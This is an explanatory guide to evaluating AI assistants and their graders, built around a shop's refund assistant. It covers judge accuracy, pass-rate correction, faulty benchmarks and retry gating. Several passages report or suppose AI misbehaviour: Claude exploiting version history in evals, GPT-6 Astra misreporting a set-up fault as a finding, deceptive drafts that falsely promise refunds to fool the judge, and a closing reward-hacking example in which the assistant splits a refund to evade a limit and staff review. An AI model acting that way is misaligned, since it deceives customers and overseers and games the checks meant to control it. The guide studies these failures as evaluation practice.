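Reviewers also make mistakes, though not always the same ones as judges. Luo and Gao compared both with labels that auditors had checked. For one agent, reviewers were right 68% of the time about whether a conversation had completed the customer's task, and the judge was right 76% of the time. Reviewers marked 73% of the completed tasks as complete, but only about half of their "complete" labels were correct. The judge marked only 54% of the completed tasks as complete, and about two-thirds of its "complete" labels were correct.

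Combining the judge with reviewers worked better than using either alone. The judge and a reviewer graded each conversation independently, and when they disagreed, a stronger reviewer saw both verdicts and the judge's reasoning and decided. Accuracy rose to 82%. It was also 82% for a second agent, compared with 75% for the judge or the reviewers alone. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the method saves the best reviewers time, because they read mainly the disputed conversations.

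### Combining scores on one case

When several graders score a trial, the team needs a rule for combining their grades into one result. The rule can require every criterion to pass, set a pass mark for the weighted total, or make some criteria compulsory and weight the rest. Chrome for Developers takes the third approach in sample code for a tool that writes company mottos, where a toxic motto scores zero whatever its other merits.

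The table applies the three rules to two replies to the kettle customer.

| | Reply A: politely refuses the refund | Reply B: issues the refund but asks for the order number again |
|---|---|---|
| Correct $40 refund in the records | Fail | Pass |
| True statement of whether a refund has gone through | Pass | Pass |
| No repeated question | Pass | Fail |
| Decision explained in plain words | Pass | Pass |
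| **All must pass** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| **Equal weights, pass mark 70%** | **Pass (75%)** | **Pass (75%)** |
| **First two compulsory, then at least half of the rest** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

Reply A passes only under the weighted sum, which counts the missing refund no more heavily than a repeated question. If the refund carried 40% of the weight, reply A would score 60% and miss the 70% pass mark. With that pass mark, any criterion that carries more than 30% of the weight is in effect compulsory, because a reply can't pass without meeting it, so it is clearer to label it that way.

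*Autorubric* also allows penalties. It adds the weights of the criteria met, subtracts the penalties, divides by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the shop deducts 20 points out of 100 for a clumsy greeting, an otherwise perfect reply scores 80% and passes. Penalties suit faults that good work elsewhere can make up for, so they don't suit an error like paying a refund on someone else's order.

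Making small adjustments to the weights probably isn't worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied how it weighted and combined them, and found no consistent improvement. Asking experts to set weights is also costly, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out. These findings don't count against compulsory criteria, which can reverse a verdict, as they do for reply A.

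The drawback of requiring everything to pass is that grading errors accumulate. If each of four judges wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, a reply that is good in all four respects passes only 81% of the time. Meta's system, for example, marked an agent as failing if any of several judges found a defect. When Luo and Gao's team first audited that combined verdict, it was no better than chance, although the measures for individual components had looked acceptable.

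### Grading the result or the steps

The refund check grades a result. The shop could also use the trace to grade the steps, such as the order in which the assistant looked things up.

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the eval's designers didn't anticipate. The assistant might read the returns policy before or after looking up the order. A grader that requires one sequence will fail good trials, and the team may then waste time fixing behavior that wasn't wrong.

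But some steps matter even when the result is right. If an assistant refunds the kettle without checking the customer's identity, the records show the same refund as if it had checked. Anthropic's example graders for a refund agent check the database and also require the agent to verify the customer's identity. Luo and Gao treat following a business's written procedure as part of a correct answer, though they found that people and judges often disagreed about whether an agent had followed it. When the step is a command in the trace, code can check for it, which avoids much of that disagreement.

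Examining the steps also helps a team find the cause of a failure. Van der Maden and colleagues found that practitioners often collected evaluation data but didn't know what to change, because they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, document retrieval or the model. If the assistant refuses the kettle refund, the team can check the trace to see whether the assistant ever opened the policy on faulty items.

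The shop can require a step only if it would object to that step being skipped even when the refund was correct. It would object to a skipped identity check before payment, but not to lookups done in a different order. It can still record the lookups for diagnosis without scoring them.

### What teams use

Teams report using people most and code least. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of the 31 respondents with deployed systems who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people. With so few answers, the share among all such teams could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The figure also includes operators and users who approve an agent's work during live use. In the study's interviews, every team that used a language model as a judge also used human review. Some sent low-confidence outputs to experts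 and checked a random sample of the rest.

Two larger surveys are more recent. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in November and December 2025. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* covers responses from May and June 2026, and about 68% of its respondents work in organisations with fewer than 100 people. Yaron (2026) gives the Notion survey's results on grading methods in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*.

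| Grader | Pan and colleagues | LangChain | Yaron |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Judge | 52% | 53% | 41% |
| Code | 42% | No figure | 36% |

The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the lower figure for judges in 2026 doesn't show that their use has fallen. The figures for human grading also cover very different levels of care. Yaron's 61% combines manual review with "vibe checks" (quick, informal looks at the output), and only 27% of respondents used a fixed set of test cases.

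Pan and colleagues suggest that teams rely on people because work such as customer support needs judgment that simple rules can't capture. Assessing a message's tone does need such judgment, but a refund is an entry in a database, which code can find at once. A shop that followed the common practice of relying on people could end up paying staff to look for that entry.

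## Checking the grader before trusting its scores

The shop's judge for repeated questions will grade thousands of conversations that no person reads, so the shop first compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample. This shows how often the judge is wrong, and whether it tends to pass bad conversations or fail good ones.

### Labelling a sample blind

The shop collects 210 past conversations. Its assistant repeats a question in about 9% of conversations, so a random sample of that size would contain only about 19 failures, too few to show how well the judge catches them. Staff search complaints and old chats for more. They shouldn't take the extra failures from conversations the judge has already flagged, because that would test it only on failures it can catch.

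Two staff members grade every conversation separately. They don't see the judge's verdicts or each other's grades, and they don't know which version of the assistant wrote the replies.

| | Second person passes | Second person fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First person passes** | 134 | 8 |
| **First person fails** | 6 | 62 |

They agree on 196 of the 210 conversations, or 93%. But each passed about two-thirds of the conversations, and two people who handed out passes at random at those rates would still agree 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

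κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people's agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.933 − 0.559) / (1 − 0.559), or 0.85. If it were 0.4, the shop would do better to rewrite the criterion than to work on the judge, because no judge can agree with both people when they disagree with each other.

The two then discuss the 14 disputed conversations and settle on 140 good and 70 bad overall. If a dispute leads them to change the criterion, as in the criteria drift described earlier, they have to regrade. At three minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, the grading takes 21 hours and costs $630.

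### Revising the judge and confirming the result

The shop sets aside 150 of the labelled conversations, 100 good and 50 bad, and runs the judge on the other 60. The judge passes 37 of the 40 good ones but fails only 11 of the 20 bad ones. Staff read the nine failures it missed and find that it often treats an open question, such as "Which item is this about?", as a request to confirm a detail, which the prompt allows. They add examples of both kinds of question to the prompt, and the judge now fails 18 of the 20 bad conversations.

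That result is too favorable because staff wrote the new examples while looking at those 20 conversations. The 150 conversations they set aside give a fairer test.

| | People: good | People: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 95 | 10 |
| **Judge fails** | 5 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a grader passes, here 95 of 100, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Some papers swap the two terms because they treat a failure as the thing to detect. With samples of this size, the true sensitivity could be from about 0.89 to 0.98 and the true specificity from about 0.67 to 0.89. If staff revise the grader's prompt again after reading the ten bad outputs that it passed, they will need new labels to confirm the next version.

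### Why raw agreement misleads

The judge agrees with people on 135 of the 150 conversations, or 90%. That figure depends heavily on how many bad conversations the sample contains. If only 5% of outputs were bad, a grader that passed everything would agree with people 95% of the time without catching a single failure. The shop's judge would agree 94% of the time on the same outputs, so raw agreement would rank it lower.

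The useless grader has a kappa of 0, which reveals the problem. But kappa also depends on the proportion of bad outputs. The shop's judge has a kappa of 0.77 on the 150 labelled conversations, a third of which are bad. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.55 if 5% were bad. Kappa is useful for comparing two people's labels when neither set is treated as the truth. For a judge, the shop should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because passing a bad conversation and failing a good one have different consequences.

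### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's two error rates distort the pass rate that it reports. It passes most of the good outputs and wrongly passes some of the bad ones, so

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

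Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

With the shop's figures, the observed pass rate is 0.75 times the true one plus 20 percentage points. If true quality falls from 90% to 80%, the observed rate falls from 87.5% to 80%, a drop of 7.5 points instead of 10. A gate that blocked only drops of more than eight points would let this candidate through.

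Lee and colleagues show that a judge overstates an assistant's pass rate when the true rate is below a certain threshold and understates it when the true rate is above. For this judge the threshold is 80%. It passes 65% of answers from an assistant that is right 60% of the time, and 91% from one that is right 95% of the time.

The unusually high share of failures in the labelled sample doesn't bias the correction, because sensitivity depends only on the good conversations and specificity only on the bad ones. Lee and colleagues show that the method remains unbiased when the labelled set and the live conversations have different shares of good outputs, as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. Inventing the extra failures could break that condition, since invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

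### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose the judge grades 400 randomly chosen live conversations and passes 350, or 87.5%. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rate is 90%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 84% to 91%, but it ignores those errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that many teams report raw judge scores with no correction or interval.

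Lee and colleagues' interval also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, it uses this variance:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / b + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / g] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations that only the judge graded, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good conversations in the labelled set. For the shop, n is 400, b is 50 and g is 100. With the adjustments, the interval runs from about 83% to 98%.

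Having the judge grade more conversations would narrow this margin only slightly. Even an unlimited number would leave about six points on each side, because 150 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues also suggest a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad outputs. For this judge, the rule gives roughly 117 good and 33 bad, because most live conversations are good and an error in the sensitivity estimate affects all of those. The shop would gain little from the change and would learn less about the failures its judge misses.

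The shop could also leave out the judge and have people grade 150 randomly chosen conversations. If 90% passed, the margin would be about five points, narrower than the judge's with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone when its error rates are low enough, and that its advantage is greatest when the true pass rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

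So for a single estimate of an assistant that is already good, human labels alone would work better for the shop. The judge becomes useful when the shop tests a new candidate every few days and can't label 150 conversations each time. It reduces the labeling only if the shop reuses the judge's error rates from one earlier measurement.

The variance formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but five trials on the same case are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew whole papers at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Each time, they also redrew the model's two error rates to reflect the limited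 number of labels, then recalculated the corrected result. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The shop can do the same by drawing whole cases, each with all its trials.

### When the correction fails

The correction needs a judge that passes good outputs more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the judge passes both equally often, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. A judge only slightly better than that is almost as useless because the formula magnifies sampling error. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.45, the denominator is 0.05, so one percentage point of sampling error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

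The formula can return an impossible rate, such as 103% if the shop's judge passed 97% of conversations. Lee and colleagues cut intervals off at 0 and 100%, which is reasonable when the excess comes from chance. In a large sample, an observed pass rate above the measured sensitivity suggests that the judge's measured error rates no longer apply.

When a judge reports no failures, scaling up its reported failure rate to account for the ones it missed still gives zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents in live use that caught only about a fifth of failure patterns and reported a 0% failure rate for one batch. The paper concludes that such a score can't be used to set an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. If the shop knew from labels that its own judge caught a fifth of bad conversations, a report of no failures in 200 conversations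 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

The formula treats people's labels as correct, but people can mislabel outputs, as Luo and Gao's reviewers often did. When people and the judge make the same mistake, such as misreading the returns policy in the same way, the correction can't reveal it.

Comparing two versions of the assistant causes the most trouble, because the judge may miss more of one version's mistakes. Suppose the baseline is right 90% of the time and the candidate 86%. The judge catches 80% of the baseline's failures but only half of the candidate's, which come with smoother explanations. It scores the baseline at 87.5% and the candidate at 88.7%. If the shop corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on the baseline, it gets 90% and 91.6%. The candidate is actually four points worse, but it appears 1.2 points better before the correction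 and 1.6 points better after it.

Fiedler found a much bigger reversal on real data. Two judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
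|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using a shared correction for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction, and correcting each model separately produced an interval too wide to use.

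PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. It starts from the human pass rate on a random sample of one version's outputs and uses the judge only to adjust that rate. Suppose people pass 88 of 100 sampled conversations, while the judge passes 86 of the same 100 and 84% of another 1,000. The judge's rate is two points lower on the larger sample, so the method lowers the human pass rate by a fraction of that difference. For a judge like the shop's, the right fraction is about 0.6, which gives 88 − 0.6 × 2, or 86.8%. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human pass rate.

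This requires a new set of labels for every version. Fiedler recommends checking J for each version before sharing error rates between them, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between versions. Passing this check isn't enough when the versions are close. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

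As a compromise, the shop can label perhaps 50 of the candidate's conversations, including as many failures as it can find, to check whether the judge has become much worse at catching failures. With every score, it should publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of labels, whether it corrected the score and what the interval covers, so that readers can judge whether a two-point gain is meaningful.

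### How far judges can be trusted

The differences at a release are usually small, because the candidate is often the baseline with one changed instruction. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually establish a judge's reliability in a different setting from the one where developers use it. They tested judges on pairs of systems closer in capability and found that every judge correlated worryingly poorly with human judgment when the systems performed similarly.

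A judge's scores can easily correlate well with people's when the systems being compared are very different. The shop's judge would score an assistant that is right 60% of the time 22.5 points below one that is right 90% of the time, and most samples would show that gap. But it would score assistants that are right 88% and 90% of the time only 1.5 points apart. Even a true published claim that a judge agrees well with people may therefore be little evidence that it can choose between a baseline and a candidate.

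Xu and colleagues also found that judges comparing each system's output with that of one fixed reference model ranked systems well only within a certain range of capability, even when their overall correlation with people was high. A shop that always compares new replies with those of its first assistant could run into this problem once nearly every candidate wins.

Judges have improved quickly on some tasks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors language models detect in policy evaluation research. The share rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026, about eighteen months later. This is strong evidence against assuming that today's judges miss most failures. But the 99% is a detection rate on a set of single-error tests, and a judge that flagged everything would also detect every error. The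 paper's check of how often reported errors were real used an earlier model. *Catching One in Five* came out only a month before the 99% result, and its judge missed most failure patterns in a different kind of work. The shop can't assume that either figure applies to its own conversations.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so. If the shop moves its assistant to the model it already uses as a judge, the score may rise only because the judge favours its own output. Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but people's labels on the new assistant's conversations are the only real test.

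A judge may also respond to features unrelated to the criterion, such as a reply's length or style. When comparing two replies, it may favour the one it reads first. The shop can measure the effect of order by having the judge compare every pair twice, with the replies swapped the second time. Suppose that, out of 50 pairs, the judge picks the same reply both times in 35, whichever reply comes first in 12, and whichever comes second in 3. Order decided the verdict in 15 pairs, mostly in favour of the first position, and the shop should count those 15 as ties.

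To test for length bias, staff can take 30 conversations that the judge has graded, add a few accurate but unnecessary sentences to the assistant's messages, and have the judge grade them again. The additions introduce no repeated questions, so no verdict on that criterion should change. The shop should also have the judge regrade the unedited conversations, because verdicts that vary between runs would otherwise look like length bias.

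### When the judge changes

A better judge can make an unchanged assistant look worse. Suppose an upgrade raises the judge's specificity from 0.80 to 0.95 and leaves its sensitivity at 0.95. For an assistant whose true pass rate is 80%, the observed rate drops from 80% to 77%, because the new judge catches failures that the old one passed. If the shop still corrects with the old error rates, it will estimate the true pass rate at 76% and may investigate a regression that never happened.

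The shop should therefore record the exact judge model and prompt with each score, and avoid model names that a provider can point to a newer version without notice. When it switches judges, it runs the new one on the labelled conversations and regrades the stored baseline. Fiedler notes that replacing a judge requires no new human labels if the team runs the new judge on the existing labelled set. That set remains useful only while it resembles current conversations, so the shop should add some recent ones each time it switches.

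### Errors in code graders and cases

A code grader that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Fixing one that was too strict about decimals accounted for part of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95%. Anthropic also found ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random elements made exact results impossible to reproduce. The model also got less restrictive software, so grading errors don't explain the whole 53-point rise. In METR's cases, graders penalised models for aiming at the score stated in the instructions, which shows that an instruction and its grader can each look reasonable alone and still conflict.

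Large, carefully reviewed benchmarks have the same faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes tests it can't see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

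In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three faults, but the problem description covered only one of them.

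The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited ones may contain more. That is already higher than the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tests AI models. Errors like these matter most when scores are high. When a model solves 80% of the problems, faulty ones can make up most of the rest, so further improvement barely shows.

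OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

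Datacurve, which built a competing benchmark, also audited SWE-Bench Pro and found wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Tests that are too strict lower a grader's sensitivity, and tests that check too little lower its specificity, so the shop can compare a code grader's verdicts with human labels, as it does with its judge's.

A team can find many faulty test cases by checking the ones that several good systems fail. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the key. If three different assistants all fail the shop's case about a toaster, a person should check the case before anyone changes an assistant.

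That search misses cases that are too easy to pass. OpenAI found a warning sign when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one task, the model's reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't clearly ask for. The shop needs to check some unexpected passes as well as some unexpected failures, because the passes can be just as informative.

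### Reading traces as an audit

Error rates measure how often a grader is wrong, but finding out why requires reading traces. As a rule, Anthropic doesn't take an eval score at face value until someone has examined the eval and read some of the traces. It suggests asking whether each failure seems fair, meaning that someone reading the trace can see what the agent got wrong. Reading traces also exposes passes that the agent didn't earn. In some internal evals, Claude gained an advantage by looking through the version history from earlier trials.

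A fault in the test set-up can also be mistaken for a finding about the system being tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who opened a few of the empty runs would have had reason to suspect the budget.

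Suppose the shop's candidate passes 176 of 200 trials and the baseline 156, a gain of ten percentage points. A member of staff reads every trial where the verdict changed. In 14 of the baseline's failures, the order lookup had timed out before the assistant could act. The candidate ran an hour later, when the lookup was working. If the baseline would otherwise have passed those 14, the gain is three points. The shop should repair the harness and run both versions again, since removing only the failures it can explain would favour the baseline.

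The reader should also check trials where both versions got the same result, because a grader that wrongly passes both shows no difference between them. Reading 30 randomly chosen passes takes an hour and a half at three minutes each. If all 30 are sound, up to about 10% of the passes could still be wrong. That limit is loose, but a sample this size would expose a grader that passes everything on a suite where a third of the outputs are bad.

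## Gating single outputs: score, revise, retry or hold

Once the shop knows how often its graders are wrong, it can also use them to gate each draft reply while a customer waits.

A draft includes any refund the assistant proposes. The software holds the refund command until the draft passes, because a grader can't recall money already sent, and a retry might pay the customer twice.

```
feedback = none
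repeat at most 3 times, or until 30 seconds have passed:
    draft = assistant(conversation, feedback)
    if a code check finds a fault in the draft:
        feedback = that fault
        try again
    verdict, comment = judge(conversation, order record, policy, draft)
    if verdict is PASS:
        issue any refund, send the reply and stop
    if verdict is UNKNOWN:
        leave the loop
    feedback = comment      # or none, to draw a fresh draft
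send the fixed holding message
hand the conversation and the drafts to staff
```

The code checks that take little compute come first. Chrome for Developers recommends retrying automatically when such a check fails, and calls this the "review and critique" pattern. The holding message is a fixed notice to the customer that a member of staff will reply. It includes nothing about whether the shop will pay, so it can't be wrong about the refund.

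### What the gate lets through

Suppose 80% of drafts are good, and the grader has the error rates that the shop measured for its judge, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **80 good drafts** | 76 | 4 |
| **20 bad drafts** | 4 | 16 |

The grader passes 80 drafts, of which 76 (95%) are good. Without the gate, customers would have received 20 bad replies instead of 4.

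On hard requests, such as disputes over whether a customer broke the kettle, only 20% of drafts are good. Out of 100 such drafts, the grader passes 19 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 bad ones, so only 54% of the released replies are good. The grader's error rates on good and bad drafts are the same as before, but four times as many drafts are bad. If the shop can recognise such requests in advance, it should send them straight to staff.

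Drawing more drafts doesn't solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of releasing a good answer within N attempts. If p is the share of good drafts, then

share of drafts that pass = s = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

chance of releasing a good answer = (p × sensitivity / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, the share of passing drafts that are good, doesn't depend on N. On the hard requests, the gate releases a reply to 35% of customers when it allows one attempt, 73% when it allows three and 99% when it allows ten. At every limit, 54% of the released replies are good.

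A gate also needs somewhere to send what it rejects. Iyengar describes coding agents that had one attempt at each software problem. They solved 32.5% of the problems when they submitted every attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model first filtered out attempts it judged likely to be wrong. The filter had rejected some correct work, and there was no second attempt to replace it. The shop avoids this loss only if its staff answer the conversations that the gate holds.

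### Later attempts are worse

The formula applies when all requests are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, retries lower the average quality of what the shop sends. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are easy and 200 are hard, and that 80% of drafts are good for the easy requests and 20% for the hard ones.

| Attempt | Replies released | Bad replies among them | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 710 | 64 | 91% |
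| Second | 174 | 27 | 84% |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 73% |

Most easy requests pass on the first attempt, so hard ones make up a growing share of later attempts. After three attempts, 61 requests are left for staff, and 55 of those are hard.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming problems until a program passed a benchmark's basic tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with free computing, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

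Retries also fix fewer requests than you would expect from the average success rate. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% across 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Ten attempts actually did so on only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. If the refund assistant lacks a page of the returns policy, its tenth draft will probably be wrong for the same reason as its first.

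A better assistant can also make the gate worse at catching errors. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming problems and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the basic tests, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Both can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 17%. A shop that upgrades its assistant should therefore expect better replies, but it can't assume that the gate will still catch the same share of wrong ones.

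### Revising with the grader's comments

A fresh draft of a hard request still has a 20% chance of being good. Revising the draft in response to a useful comment can raise that chance. If half of the revised drafts are good and the grader's error rates stay the same, 83% of the revised drafts that pass will be good, compared with 54% of the fresh drafts that pass.

Revision can help more than redrawing, but it can also do more harm, because a comment also reveals the grader's criteria to the assistant. Suppose the revised replies are no better than before but sound more convincing, so the grader passes half of the bad ones instead of a fifth. Then only 32% of the released replies are good.

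*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this loop, in which one model wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it up to four times. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies, based on evaluators' preferences, rose from 25 to 75, but its success rate on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models often couldn't tell that an answer was wrong, and ChatGPT commented that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. The gain in mathematics rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was incorrect.

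Specific comments helped ChatGPT most when it rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment. It scored 43 with specific comments, 31 with generic ones and 0 with none. In the kettle case, "apply the policy correctly" is a generic comment. A specific one would be "the draft applied the 30-day limit, but the customer reported a fault, and faulty items have a one-year limit."

Specific comments can also mislead. In the first example above, 4 of the 20 drafts the grader failed were good. A confident comment on one of those may turn a correct refund into a refusal. Madaan and colleagues also saw revisions improve one quality while damaging another. The shop's grader therefore has to apply every criterion to each revision, including those the previous draft met.

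These models date from 2023. Newer ones find many more errors, but self-correction recovered no accuracy in the 2026 benchmark that InfoQ described. A model that misreads the policy while drafting may misread it again while grading its own draft.

Changing or adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. On hard science questions, the extra calls helped by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of drafts.

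Giving a judge better information may help more than getting another opinion. The judge in the shop's loop gets the original order record and policy. If it saw only the assistant's summary of them, it couldn't detect that the summary gave the wrong delivery date.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

The shop could generate N drafts, score them all and send the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first that passes. This method, called best-of-N, works well when the highest-scoring drafts are the best ones. But a larger N also gives the grader more chances to badly overrate a draft, and the shop is then likely to send that draft.

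Suppose 79% of drafts are good and score about 80 out of 100, while 20% are plainly bad and score about 40. In the remaining 1%, the assistant warmly assures the customer that the money is on its way even though it has proposed no refund, and the judge gives these deceptive drafts 95. The highest-scoring of N drafts is good if at least one is good and none is deceptive, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.2^N.

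| Drafts (N) | Chance that the highest-scoring draft is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

The first few drafts help because they replace plainly bad replies. After that, each extra draft mainly adds another chance of a deceptive one, while the winning score rises or stays the same. If the shop instead sent the first draft that scored at least 70, about 99% of its released replies would be good however many attempts it allowed, because the 1% of drafts that are deceptive would have no advantage over the good ones.

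Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues of how optimising against a learned score can degrade true performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true quality also rose and then fell as N grew in best-of-N with a small learned scorer. A rule that draws a draft at random but favours high scores did considerably better once the researchers had tuned how strongly it favoured them.

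*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later reported only a modest benefit from the softer rule. It tested the rule on models that control robots, using it to choose among 75 candidate actions in 60 test cases. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scoring error. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that combining several scorers reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

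Whether the top scores can be trusted depends on the task. Iyengar compared best-of-N, using a combined score from many graders, with sending an answer that a judge had passed. On the mathematics problems, best-of-N was right 86 to 93% of the time and the judge's method about 81%. On the science questions, best-of-N was right only about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% for a single judge call. The shop can find out whether its own top scores are reliable by having staff label the winning drafts separately, since the judge's error rates on ordinary drafts don't apply to the winners.

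### Passing the check without doing the task

The bad drafts described so far passed by accident, but an agent can also find a way around a check that it can't, or doesn't, satisfy honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, called reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose a code check rejects the assistant's $140 refund for a coffee machine because the limit is $100. The assistant then proposes two refunds, one of $100 and one of $40. Each command passes, and the claim never reaches the staff who were supposed to review it.

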